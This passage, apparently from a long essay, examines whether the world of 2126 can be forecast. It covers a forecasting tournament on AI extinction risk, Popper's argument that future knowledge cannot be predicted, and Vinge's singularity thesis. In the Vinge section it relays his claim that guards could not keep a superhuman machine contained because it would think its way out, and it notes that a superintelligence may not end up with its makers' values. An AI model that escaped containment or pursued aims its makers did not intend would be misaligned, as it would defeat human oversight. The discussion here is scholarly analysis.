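The groups' forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe differed only by a factor of two, at 4 and 8 per cent, but specialists gave extinction through AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. The superforecasters' figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Metaculus' professionals, who had similarly good short-range records. The professionals gave a 16 per cent chance of the population falling to 500 million, even though that would be far worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity. Their deadline was 22 years later and their definition of "human"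 was narrower, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

Months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts, which puzzled the organisers, since they had rewarded people for persuading each other. Part of the explanation may be that nothing happened during the tournament that could show who was right. The two groups also tended to reason differently. Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, which for human extinction is zero. Many AI specialists begin with an argument about what machines more capable than people would do, for which no past cases exist. New facts about the base rate need not affect someone who relies on the argument, or the reverse.

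Selection may also have contributed. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Superforecasters could reasonably suspect that some experts chose their field because they were already worried, though experts could reply that people who take a danger seriously are the ones who study it.

The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and gave them eight weeks to find the source of their disagreement. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The groups understood each other's arguments fairly well. They disagreed less about the years up to 2030 than about what would follow, which limits how far near-term events can settle the dispute.

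### What the first results showed

By 2025, some of the tournament's short-range questions could be scored, and the institute published the results. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

By contrast, both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute had asked how well AI systems would do on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and whether one would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent,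 and specialists 24.6 per cent.

Both groups therefore expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand the pace of AI should now favour the specialists by nearly four to one, based on the Olympiad question alone. They should not multiply the odds again in full for each of the other questions, because one general mistake about AI progress could explain all four results.

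The specialists' better record on the speed of AI does not show that they are right about its danger. Their forecast of extinction combines a claim about how capable machines will become with a claim about what such machines would do to people, and the four questions test only the first. The institute also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and the probability of extinction they gave, so a reader could not choose a number for 2100 by trusting only the most accurate forecasters.

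The results are a reason to trust the Metaculus forecasts for 2122 less. The professionals wrote their answers at about the same time as the tournament, before OpenAI released GPT-4. They probably shared the tournament participants' view of AI, so they would have expected slower progress than there has been. Anyone using their forecasts today should give more weight to the scenarios in which AI changes the economy early.

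### Incentives without resolution

*What will be the global total fertility rate in the following years?* (casens, 2022), a Metaculus question, has drawn forecasts from 125 people. The last of these forecasts is due to be settled on 2 August 2123, so almost none of the forecasters will live to see how accurate they were.

Cash prizes do little to encourage accurate forecasts a century ahead. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a prize of $100 payable in a century is worth about $5 today, and it would go to the winner's heirs. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 for the three-year ones. For 2032, 2052 and 2122 together, it offered $4,000 for useful comments, so forecasters had no financial reason to spend more time on their probabilities for 2122.

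As a substitute, the Persuasion Tournament asked participants to predict each other's answers as well as give their own, and the organisers could score those predictions at once. The idea is that if the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one. But the method also rewards shared mistakes. Suppose a forecaster has found a good reason to think a risk is 10 per cent, but the other panel's median will be 1 per cent. If she cannot tell them the reason, she gets the best score by predicting 1 per cent. If the organisers had used superforecasters' opinions to score the Olympiad question, an accurate forecaster would have seemed wrong until July 2025.

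Near-term questions are a better check because forecasts can be compared with what happens. They work well when the distant event depends on the near one. For example, someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2060 should expect certain capabilities by 2030, and loses credibility if those capabilities don't appear. Near-term questions help less when people disagree about events that start only after 2030, as the worried group and the sceptics largely did.

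Tetlock's study offers some evidence that early accuracy lasts, because the proliferation specialists were more accurate than everyone else at 5 years and still were at 25. The study also contains one 100-year forecast. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists gave averages of 5, 11, 29 and 40 per cent, and everyone else gave 13, 18, 30 and 42 per cent.

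No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better score so far. But this is only one outcome, and when an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast scores best even if the world was just lucky. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else.

The specialists' forecasts were more consistent. A constant risk of 11 per cent per 25 years adds up to 37 per cent over a century, close to the 40 per cent they gave. For the others, 18 per cent per 25 years would add up to 55 per cent, but they gave 42. The two groups' forecasts for 2097 are almost the same, so knowing which group has done better so far makes little difference to the forecast.

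### Forecasts or opinion polls

Some critics within the forecasting community say the Persuasion Tournament's figures are opinion poll results and should not be called forecasts. They argue that a long-range probability depends on a chain of conditions that grows with every decade, that events such as human extinction have no base rate, and that nobody has shown such probabilities to be accurate. In their view, asking participants to predict one another's opinions does not help, because it still measures opinion. They would use the results as background for short-range forecasts, which people can test, but would not offer them to governments as predictions.

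The nuclear-war forecasts give the critics some support. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of war than people who considered it robust, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. Specialist knowledge made almost no difference to the 100-year forecasts. As in an opinion poll, much of a respondent's answer for 2097 was predictable from his general view of deterrence.

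Tetlock and colleagues reply that a sceptic who gives skilled forecasters no weight at all must be certain that some abrupt change has made their past success irrelevant. Few people could justify that certainty. The critics' proposal is also difficult in practice, because a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war is acting on some estimate of the risk, even if it is unwritten, and a written estimate is easier to challenge.

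How much weight a panel deserves therefore depends on the subject. If a panel of proliferation specialists ranked countries today by how likely they were to have nuclear weapons in 2051, its ranking would deserve real weight, because a similar panel has already done well at this over 25 years. A ranking for 2126 would deserve less, and a panel on borders would deserve little more weight than the base rate. No panel has a comparable record on extinction through AI. The two groups in the tournament differ by a factor of eight, and both misjudged the speed of AI progress within three years. The range from 0.4 to 3 per cent shows how far informed people disagree, but the true risk could easily lie outside it.

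## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Better questions, data and incentives might improve many of the forecasts described so far, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts cannot be improved. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown that, "for strictly logical reasons", nobody can predict the future course of history.

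Popper used the word "historicism" for the view that the main aim of social science is to predict history, and that it can do so by finding the laws or trends behind events. His main example was Marxism, which predicted that socialism would replace capitalism. As a young man, he had accepted for a time that anyone who knew socialism was coming had a duty to help bring it about.

Popper starts from the premises that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and that no theory of history can predict events as theoretical physics predicts the motions of the planets. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935. He thought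 they showed historicism to be a poor method but did not refute it, and he only later arrived at the argument about knowledge, which he considered a refutation.

Without qualification, the conclusion is too strong. Weather affects ice-cream sales, and nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but we can still predict that sales will be higher in summer than in winter. Popper limits his claim by saying that he has refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He also allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that a certain policy will raise prices. So the more sensitive a subject is to new knowledge, the more predictions about it the argument rules out.

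### Why a predictor cannot predict itself

Popper found it almost obvious that nobody can predict new knowledge, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited its technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. In a preprint on free will, Takács traces the argument to two papers Popper published in 1950.

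Suppose a computer has access to every relevant law and its own exact state at noon, and someone asks it to predict everything it will have printed by one o'clock. It must first describe its starting state, which takes time, and then work through all its own steps up to one o'clock, including those it takes to make the prediction. If working through a step takes at least as long as carrying it out, the computer cannot finish before one o'clock, and by then its answer is no longer a prediction.

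But a computer can sometimes predict its answers without working through every step. One that prints "yes" every minute can immediately predict its next sixty answers. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, although for many programs the answer is easy. Popper's proof likewise shows that a predictor cannot predict all its future results, but it does not rule out predicting some of them.

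In the 1950 papers, Popper also used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He imagined asking a computer to predict whether it could later answer a question about the consistency of the information it would have by then. By Gödel's theorem, the computer cannot settle that question, so it cannot predict its own success. This version of the argument is weaker because an engineer could build a computer that answers every such question with an error message, which it could easily predict.

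Popper applied the result to groups of predictors that exchange their findings, and so to whole societies. It does not apply directly to someone who predicts other people's discoveries. Such a predictor would need to know nearly everything that might affect those people's thinking, which is hopeless for a human in practice but not logically contradictory.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credits Popper, gives a version without computers in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His listener asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that he has invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it later.

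MacIntyre applies this only to radically new concepts, which makes his claim narrower than Popper's and easier to defend. But the wheel example works because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one, whereas many people described aeroplanes long before anybody built one that flew.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now. In the same way, a professor could tell his students that they will fail some exam questions because they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic cannot show that there will be important discoveries that nobody can foresee today.

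The next century will almost certainly bring surprises, as Mises Wire accepts, but the evidence for this comes from history. For example, Watkins's list of predictions for the year 2000 doesn't include computers or antibiotics. Predicting that there will be surprises is itself a very safe forecast about the growth of knowledge.

### Predicting that and predicting how

People who don't know the answer to a question can often predict that someone will find it. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. In 2003 they announced that they had finished, although some stretches remained unread. The planners had correctly predicted a large growth in knowledge, even though biologists knew very little of the sequence in 1990.

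The biologists already had a method and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Without a method, it is much harder to say when an answer will come. In a lecture in about 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly compared three unsolved problems. He thought he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might see one of Fermat's last theorem. He said nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. Mathematicians proved that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental about ten years later and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

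Some forecasts about knowledge are about what will not be discovered. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, so nobody will have found one by 2126. Physics supports similar forecasts about machines that cannot be built.

Forecasters can also use probabilities. A drug company may expect about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials to reach the market, without knowing which. But forecasters can only assign a probability to something they can describe, so nobody could have estimated the chance of the wheel being invented before someone had the idea of a wheel. For discoveries of that kind, they can only assign a probability to a broader statement, such as that one of the ten largest industries in 2126 will depend on a scientific principle nobody has yet thought of.

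The histories of spaceflight and nuclear energy show how much easier forecasting is when people already know the principle. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a study of space travel by rocket that used the equation

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁).

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass after burning its propellant. To reach orbit, a rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed as propellants, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when its tanks are empty, so propellant makes up 88 per cent of the launch weight.

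That was difficult engineering, but it was physically possible. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 54 years later, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out from his equation when the launch would happen or that the rocket would be a converted nuclear missile.

By 1930, physicists had known for decades that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, and Birkenhead predicted that somebody would release it. But nobody knew how to do so on a useful scale. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Birkenhead was right, but nothing known at the time showed that his forecast was better than Rutherford's opinion.

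Shortly after Rutherford's speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. His conditional forecast was sound, and the discovery of uranium fission five years later supplied the missing fact. A forecaster in 1890 could not have made even this conditional forecast, because nobody had much reason to ask whether atoms could supply power until Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896.

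Popper's claim is therefore largely correct for discoveries that need a new principle, but too broad because it also covers those that apply a known one. Unlike a forecast for next year, which mostly involves known principles, a forecast for 2126 has to allow for new ones discovered over the next century.

### Climate change and dangerous AI

Popper's argument has reappeared in a dispute over longtermism, the view that what people do now matters most for its effects on the far future. Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021) uses it against forecasts of humanity's future, including the arrival of superintelligent machines.

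Masrani was answering Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had criticised an earlier essay in the same series. Daniel pointed out that people plan for the climate of 2100, although relevant knowledge will grow a great deal before then. He saw no reason why Popper's argument should make planning for dangerous AI pointless if it does not make climate planning pointless. He thought AI was harder to predict than the climate, but not different in kind. He also argued that a forecast of warming by 2100 is not much use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

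Masrani replies that climate forecasts rely on laws, whereas AI forecasts rely on trends. Physical laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. A trend such as Moore's law can stop at any time. Popper called confusing the two "the central mistake of historicism".

The distinction is sound, but it does not separate climate from AI as clearly as Masrani suggests. Warming by 2100 depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn, and no physical law determines that. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of about 1.4 degrees Celsius of warming by the end of the century in its lowest-emissions scenario and 4.4 degrees in its highest. Scientists can use physics to forecast warming only if they assume a level of emissions. Masrani himself says in an appendix that many climate forecasts for 80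 or 100 years ahead are basically meaningless because the necessary information is missing. This weakens his reply to Daniel, who had used climate change as an example of useful long-range prediction.

Laws also give reliable forecasts only where nobody interferes. The prediction for Halley's Comet assumes that no one will divert it. That assumption is safe for 2061, but it would be much less safe for a return a thousand years from now, if people or machines could move comets by then.

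A trend can be useful without being a law. Farmer and Lafond measured how far technology costs strayed from their trends over periods of up to 20 years, and a forecaster can use that record to estimate a forecast's likely error. Masrani accepts that people may extend trends, though not arbitrarily far. He also calls the prediction that AGI will arrive within 50 years completely nonsensical, but this does not follow from Popper's argument, because the prediction specifies a capability and a deadline without describing how the machine will work. The prediction may be poorly supported, but Birkenhead's forecast of atomic energy was also poorly supported and came true.

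Masrani's criticism has more force against estimates of how many people will ever live. He quotes a longtermist paper whose scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. He regards these figures as limitless extrapolation, though each is calculated from an assumed population and an assumed duration rather than from a measured trend. But the largest figure depends on digital minds, which nobody yet knows how to make, and nobody can test the probability a forecaster assigns to that scenario.

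In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) took a position between these two. He tried to distinguish the kinds of prediction that are possible from those that are not, and to show where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal". He also discussed how researchers could study large-scale history and the far future by making claims that evidence might refute.

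*Can we predict the future course of history?* describes cliodynamics, in which Peter Turchin builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them on historical data. He regards unconditional statements about the future as prophecy. A model that passed the historical tests could support a conditional forecast for 2126, although all its data would come from societies without machines more intelligent than people.

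### Whether more intelligence would help

Part of Popper's argument would not apply to a more intelligent predictor. Samizdata's *Historicism and science* (2009) imagines an advanced civilisation whose AIs have studied many others across the galaxy. It could predict how less advanced civilisations would develop, since it would already know what they had yet to learn. It could not predict its own future unless it found an older civilisation willing to communicate with it.

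An AI that knew far more than people might similarly predict what they would discover without its help. But if it published a full description of a discovery, people would have the knowledge at once, as in MacIntyre's Stone Age example. History would also depend on what the AI learned next, which, by Popper's proof, it could not fully predict. Forecasters today have no such AI to use and, if Vinge is right, could not predict what one would do.

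Publishing a forecast can also make it false. Suppose a computer must print 0 or 1 to predict which of two buttons a machine will press, and the machine reads the printout and presses the other one. A more intelligent computer would also fail, because either answer would be wrong. Takács concludes from a similar paradox that no omniscient predictor can exist, even outside the physical world. In the button example, however, an observer who kept the forecast secret could predict the button correctly.

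Most public forecasts are less fragile than this. A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for it. Suppose some voters stay at home when they expect long queues, so that publishing a forecast of x per cent turnout produces an actual turnout of 80 − x/2 per cent. A forecast of 53.3 per cent will then come true.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, gives a different reason to expect only modest gains from intelligence. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. In the paper's example, a computer replaces a number with its square minus 1.9 once a second. If the starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends the forecast only to 74 seconds, a gain of about four seconds for each tenfold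 improvement.

The paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at prediction and planning. Even someone with a poor measurement can predict that the number will stay between −2 and 2, and a forecast for 2126 usually needs only such a range. The paper also reports that a chess program gained little from searching many more positions. But this test could not show what a better method of play would find, because the standard for judging the program's moves was the same program's choices after a longer search.

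### Which forecasts for 2126 survive

Popper's argument rules out writing a full history of the next hundred years in advance. Nobody can list the main scientific ideas of 2126, explain machines that will depend on principles still unknown, or put events in order when the order depends on who discovers what first. The argument also rules out claims that a law of history guarantees a particular outcome.

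Popper's argument still allows many narrower forecasts. A forecaster can predict that no spacecraft will have travelled faster than light without describing the discovery that would make this possible, because the prediction is that no such discovery will happen. A permanent settlement on Mars would probably need no new scientific principle, but it would need much lower costs. New knowledge might lower them enough, so a forecaster can give the settlement a probability but should not be certain either way.

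The forecast that the United States will still have its 1787 constitution survives Popper's argument for another reason. Its base rate comes from a century in which people invented nuclear weapons, antibiotics and computers, so it already includes the effects of discoveries that hardly anyone foresaw. A forecaster can use it without predicting the next century's discoveries, as long as she assumes that they will not disrupt governments much more than the last century's did. That assumption might be false if there is a singularity.

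## Vinge's claim that nothing can be predicted beyond the singularity

Popper argued that people cannot predict what they have yet to discover. Vernor Vinge's unpredictability thesis is instead about what machines more intelligent than people would do. On his view, even a forecaster who knew every scientific discovery of the next century could not say how such machines would use those discoveries.

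Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman minds will direct events after the singularity. He reasoned that people cannot foresee the choices of minds greater than their own, so the models they now use to predict events will fail once those minds are in charge. He called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge's thesis depends almost entirely on the claim that people cannot foresee such choices, which he supports mainly with analogies. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at a single human insight. Only strong superhumanity could make the future unpredictable in the way Vinge means, because a sped-up human mind would still have human motives and make human mistakes.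 People could predict it about as well as they predict each other, though they would have much less time to do it.

The same essay makes a prediction that the thesis seems to rule out. Vinge argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would find a way out within some years of its own time. Three such years would be about a minute and a half for the guards. He bases this prediction on the machine's wish to get out and its advantage in speed, without saying how it would escape. The machine in this example is only weakly superhuman, but Vinge gives no reason to think that a more intelligent one would find escape harder.

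### Strong and weak forms of the thesis

In its strong form, the thesis is that nobody can know anything about the post-singularity world. In its weak form, it is that people can know some general features of that world but not the details. A forecaster who accepts the weak form would not try to name the main industries of 2126, but could still say that whoever runs civilisation will need energy.

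Vinge used both forms. He stated the strong form in the *Wired* interview in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, with the phrase "completely unknowable". In the 1993 essay he writes that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable, and an empire of only a few planets seemed to belong to beings beyond human understanding.

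The writers' difficulty is better evidence for the weak form of the claim. As Vinge says, they were trying to write specific stories, and a story needs characters whose thoughts a reader can follow. A novelist who can't write a conversation between two superhuman minds may still correctly predict that they would exchange information much faster than people can speak.

Vinge makes that prediction himself later in the essay. He also expects superhuman beings to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to find uses for machines of roughly human ability. He thinks that some notions of ethics would still apply. All of these predictions contradict the strong form. In a conference talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", a weaker claim that a forecaster can act on by giving wider ranges.

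### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test the idea. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. They continued the discussion for two weeks in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Vinge noticed that the commentators most often criticized his claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. Earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person.

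Hanson objected on economic grounds to Vinge's expectation that progress would accelerate as minds became more intelligent. He argued that designers make the easy improvements first, so their task gets harder as they get better at it. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen at a steady rate over the twentieth century. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same rate.

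He also argued that a single gain in intelligence makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but does not change the later growth rate. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes 19 times as large in a century. A single 50 per cent jump in output makes that 29 times, whereas doubling the growth rate makes it 339 times.

If Hanson is right, economists' models would not suddenly stop working when superhuman minds appeared. But his evidence comes from people using better tools, and none of those tools could do the whole job of designing its successor. In the email discussion collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he granted for the sake of argument that computers might dominate the economy while their total power kept growing at its existing rate. He estimated that the economy would then double about every two years, and was not sure this was fast enough for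 Vinge's scenario. Yet growth at that rate would multiply output a thousandfold in 20 years, which would make most forecasts based on past growth badly wrong.

Hanson also objected to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, which live among humans without understanding what humans are doing. He answered that goldfish don't understand because they cannot think abstractly at all. People think abstractly and have a general language that lets them describe almost any system, including minds unlike their own. He added that groups understand things that no single member does. He saw little reason to think that superhuman minds would need concepts that nobody could explain to a human.

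That is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand the post-singularity world, but a weaker one to the claim that they cannot predict it. A forecaster needs the concepts for describing that world today, and like MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet, she cannot use a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment called "Singularity and Predictability", separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that what follows is unpredictable. Bostrom was not at all sure that the third claim was true, even if the first two were. He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means both that people know little about the post-singularity world and that they cannot learn more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because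 they could not tell which actions would help.

Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, he thought economics would predict part of their behaviour. He also thought that a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, so a short list of likely values might give a short list of likely futures. The exception for mistakes is important because nobody has yet shown how to give a machine exactly the values its makers intend. Bostrom conceded that even the right list would leave a lot unknown. If a machine tried to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, people today could not work out what arrangement of matter it would choose.

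The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can predict something usefully whenever they have reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others, and that ruling out even a few outcomes is a prediction. His example was a 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only physics familiar since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future machines before inventing them.

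Nielsen's point also shows why a forecaster cannot express total ignorance by giving every statement about a post-singularity 2126 a probability of 50 per cent. Three such statements are that people direct civilisation, that machines direct it, and that there is no civilisation. At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150 per cent. To give them probabilities, a forecaster has to decide how likely each is compared with the others.

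Max More, another philosopher, argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, all of which take time. He expected a surge of progress without a sudden break. If he is right, forecasts would gradually become less reliable rather than become impossible beyond a certain point.

Hal Finney, a programmer, used a less favourable analogy than Vinge's goldfish. Even if people are like insects beside a superhuman mind, he wrote, insects predict humans in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies flee from any large animal, which protects them from people with nets, and cockroaches have thrived in human houses. But butterflies evolved among large animals, and evolution did not prepare them for insecticides or ploughed-up meadows, which kill far more of them than nets do. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds correctly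 and miss what affects them most.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the "mild form".

He had also come to think that a more ordinary kind of superhuman was plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious. A superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's, but draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work to make decisions. It would look to an observer like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could understand what it wanted, even if they could not see how it reached its conclusions.

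Early in the discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly persuaded him not to take "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked the word. Nine days later, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because a forecaster who knows only that the future will be "less understandable" cannot work out how much wider to make her range. The mild claim is easier to defend than the strong one partly because it implies so little.

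Vinge later read an essay by Hanson on the economics of the singularity. Hanson quotes Vinge as saying that it contained "spectacular insights", although "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part. Vinge's praise is hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing can be known about what lies beyond the singularity.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, seems at first to support Vinge, because only an equally good player could predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that even the people who write such a program give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided.

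But Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes the result: as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Chess ratings allow a rough calculation. In the standard Elo system, a player whose rating is higher by d points should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

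where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, 400 points gives 91 per cent and 800 points gives 99 per cent. A spectator who does not understand a single move can use the formula.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show that confidence in the result does not come from predicting the moves. Suppose a weak player writes down how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move in every position, and that these probabilities are well calibrated. A computer then chooses its moves at random, using the same probabilities. At each turn, the weak player is exactly as uncertain about the computer's move as about Kasparov's, yet he should expect Kasparov to play far better, because Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win and the probabilities do not capture that. Because the weak player cannot always tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder,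 he has to give some blunders a small probability. If the computer has a 2 per cent chance of blundering at each turn, it has a 55 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

The method works only if the forecaster knows the player's goal. Suppose spectators are watching a very strong program but do not know whether it is playing ordinary chess or the variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. They can predict that the program will probably achieve its goal, but not whether it will checkmate its opponent or lose all its pieces. Greater strength makes the outcome harder to predict, because a weak program would end up somewhere in the middle in either game, while a strong one will reach one extreme or the other.

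A superintelligence with unknown aims widens the range of possible worlds in 2126. Even if forecasters knew the aims of several superintelligences of similar ability, they could not say which would win if those aims were incompatible, just as a spectator cannot predict the winner of a game between two equally strong grandmasters.

Knowing an agent's aim also helps little in predicting side effects. Yudkowsky compares the chess player with a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive. However, someone who lives along the way may care only about which streets the car takes. Many statements about 2126 concern side effects like these. For example, a superintelligence might not care whether national governments still make most laws, and the outcome would then depend on how it pursued some other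 aim.

Predictions about the chess program are also safe because it can only play chess. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. A machine that could write software, hire people and run factories would not be limited in this way, and forecasters could not list the actions open to it.

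### What a black hole hides

Vinge's comparison with a black hole makes the strong form of his claim sound more scientific than it is. People who repeat the comparison often confuse the event horizon with the singularity. The event horizon is a boundary, and nothing inside it, including light, can get out. The singularity is at the centre, where the quantities in Einstein's equations become infinite and the theory gives no answer.

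An event horizon hides what happens inside a black hole from anyone outside, but not the black hole's mass, spin or electric charge. Astronomers have tracked stars orbiting outside the horizon of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and calculated from their paths that the black hole has about four million times the mass of the Sun.

Physicists can even predict some of what happens behind the horizon. By Einstein's theory, an astronaut who fell into that black hole would reach the centre little more than a minute after crossing the horizon, whatever she did to delay it. Nobody outside could observe this. People who lived through Vinge's singularity, by contrast, could see what happened but, on his thesis, could not have predicted it.

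The event horizon is therefore a poor analogy for the limits of forecasting. An event horizon blocks observation, but nobody can observe any part of the future, including next week's weather. Forecasters rely instead on models that they expect to keep working. Forecasting beyond a singularity would depend on whether any model still worked, and the analogy doesn't help answer that.

The centre of the black hole is a better comparison, because a model does fail there. Vinge explained in 1998 that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", not that anything becomes infinite. But most physicists take the failure at the centre as a sign that Einstein's theory is incomplete, and look for a better one. The failure of one model does not prove that every other model will fail.

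A point beyond which nothing can be predicted would also need a date. In his 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a "hard takeoff", in which the whole change might take less than 100 hours, with a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose beginning and end people might dispute. Forecasters could check their models against a soft takeoff as it unfolded and replace the ones that failed, so the black hole analogy suits only the hard takeoff.

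### Silence and irrefutable claims

Forecasters can use the strong form of the claim as an excuse to say nothing. In *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the Extropians' list from July 1998, Hanson challenged a member who did not see how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about superintelligence. When pressed, the member repeated that nobody could be certain, but added that he personally favoured more conservative scenarios. He therefore had a forecast, but had avoided defending it by declaring the subject unknowable.

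Hanson complained in the symposium that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to look further. He quoted Anders Sandberg's remark that calling something unknowable ends inquiry much as appealing to God's will does. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating himself, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". But the religious tone has lasted. Broderick (2012), a novelist and critic who took part in the symposium, compares the beings beyond the singularity to the terrible angels in Rilke's poems.

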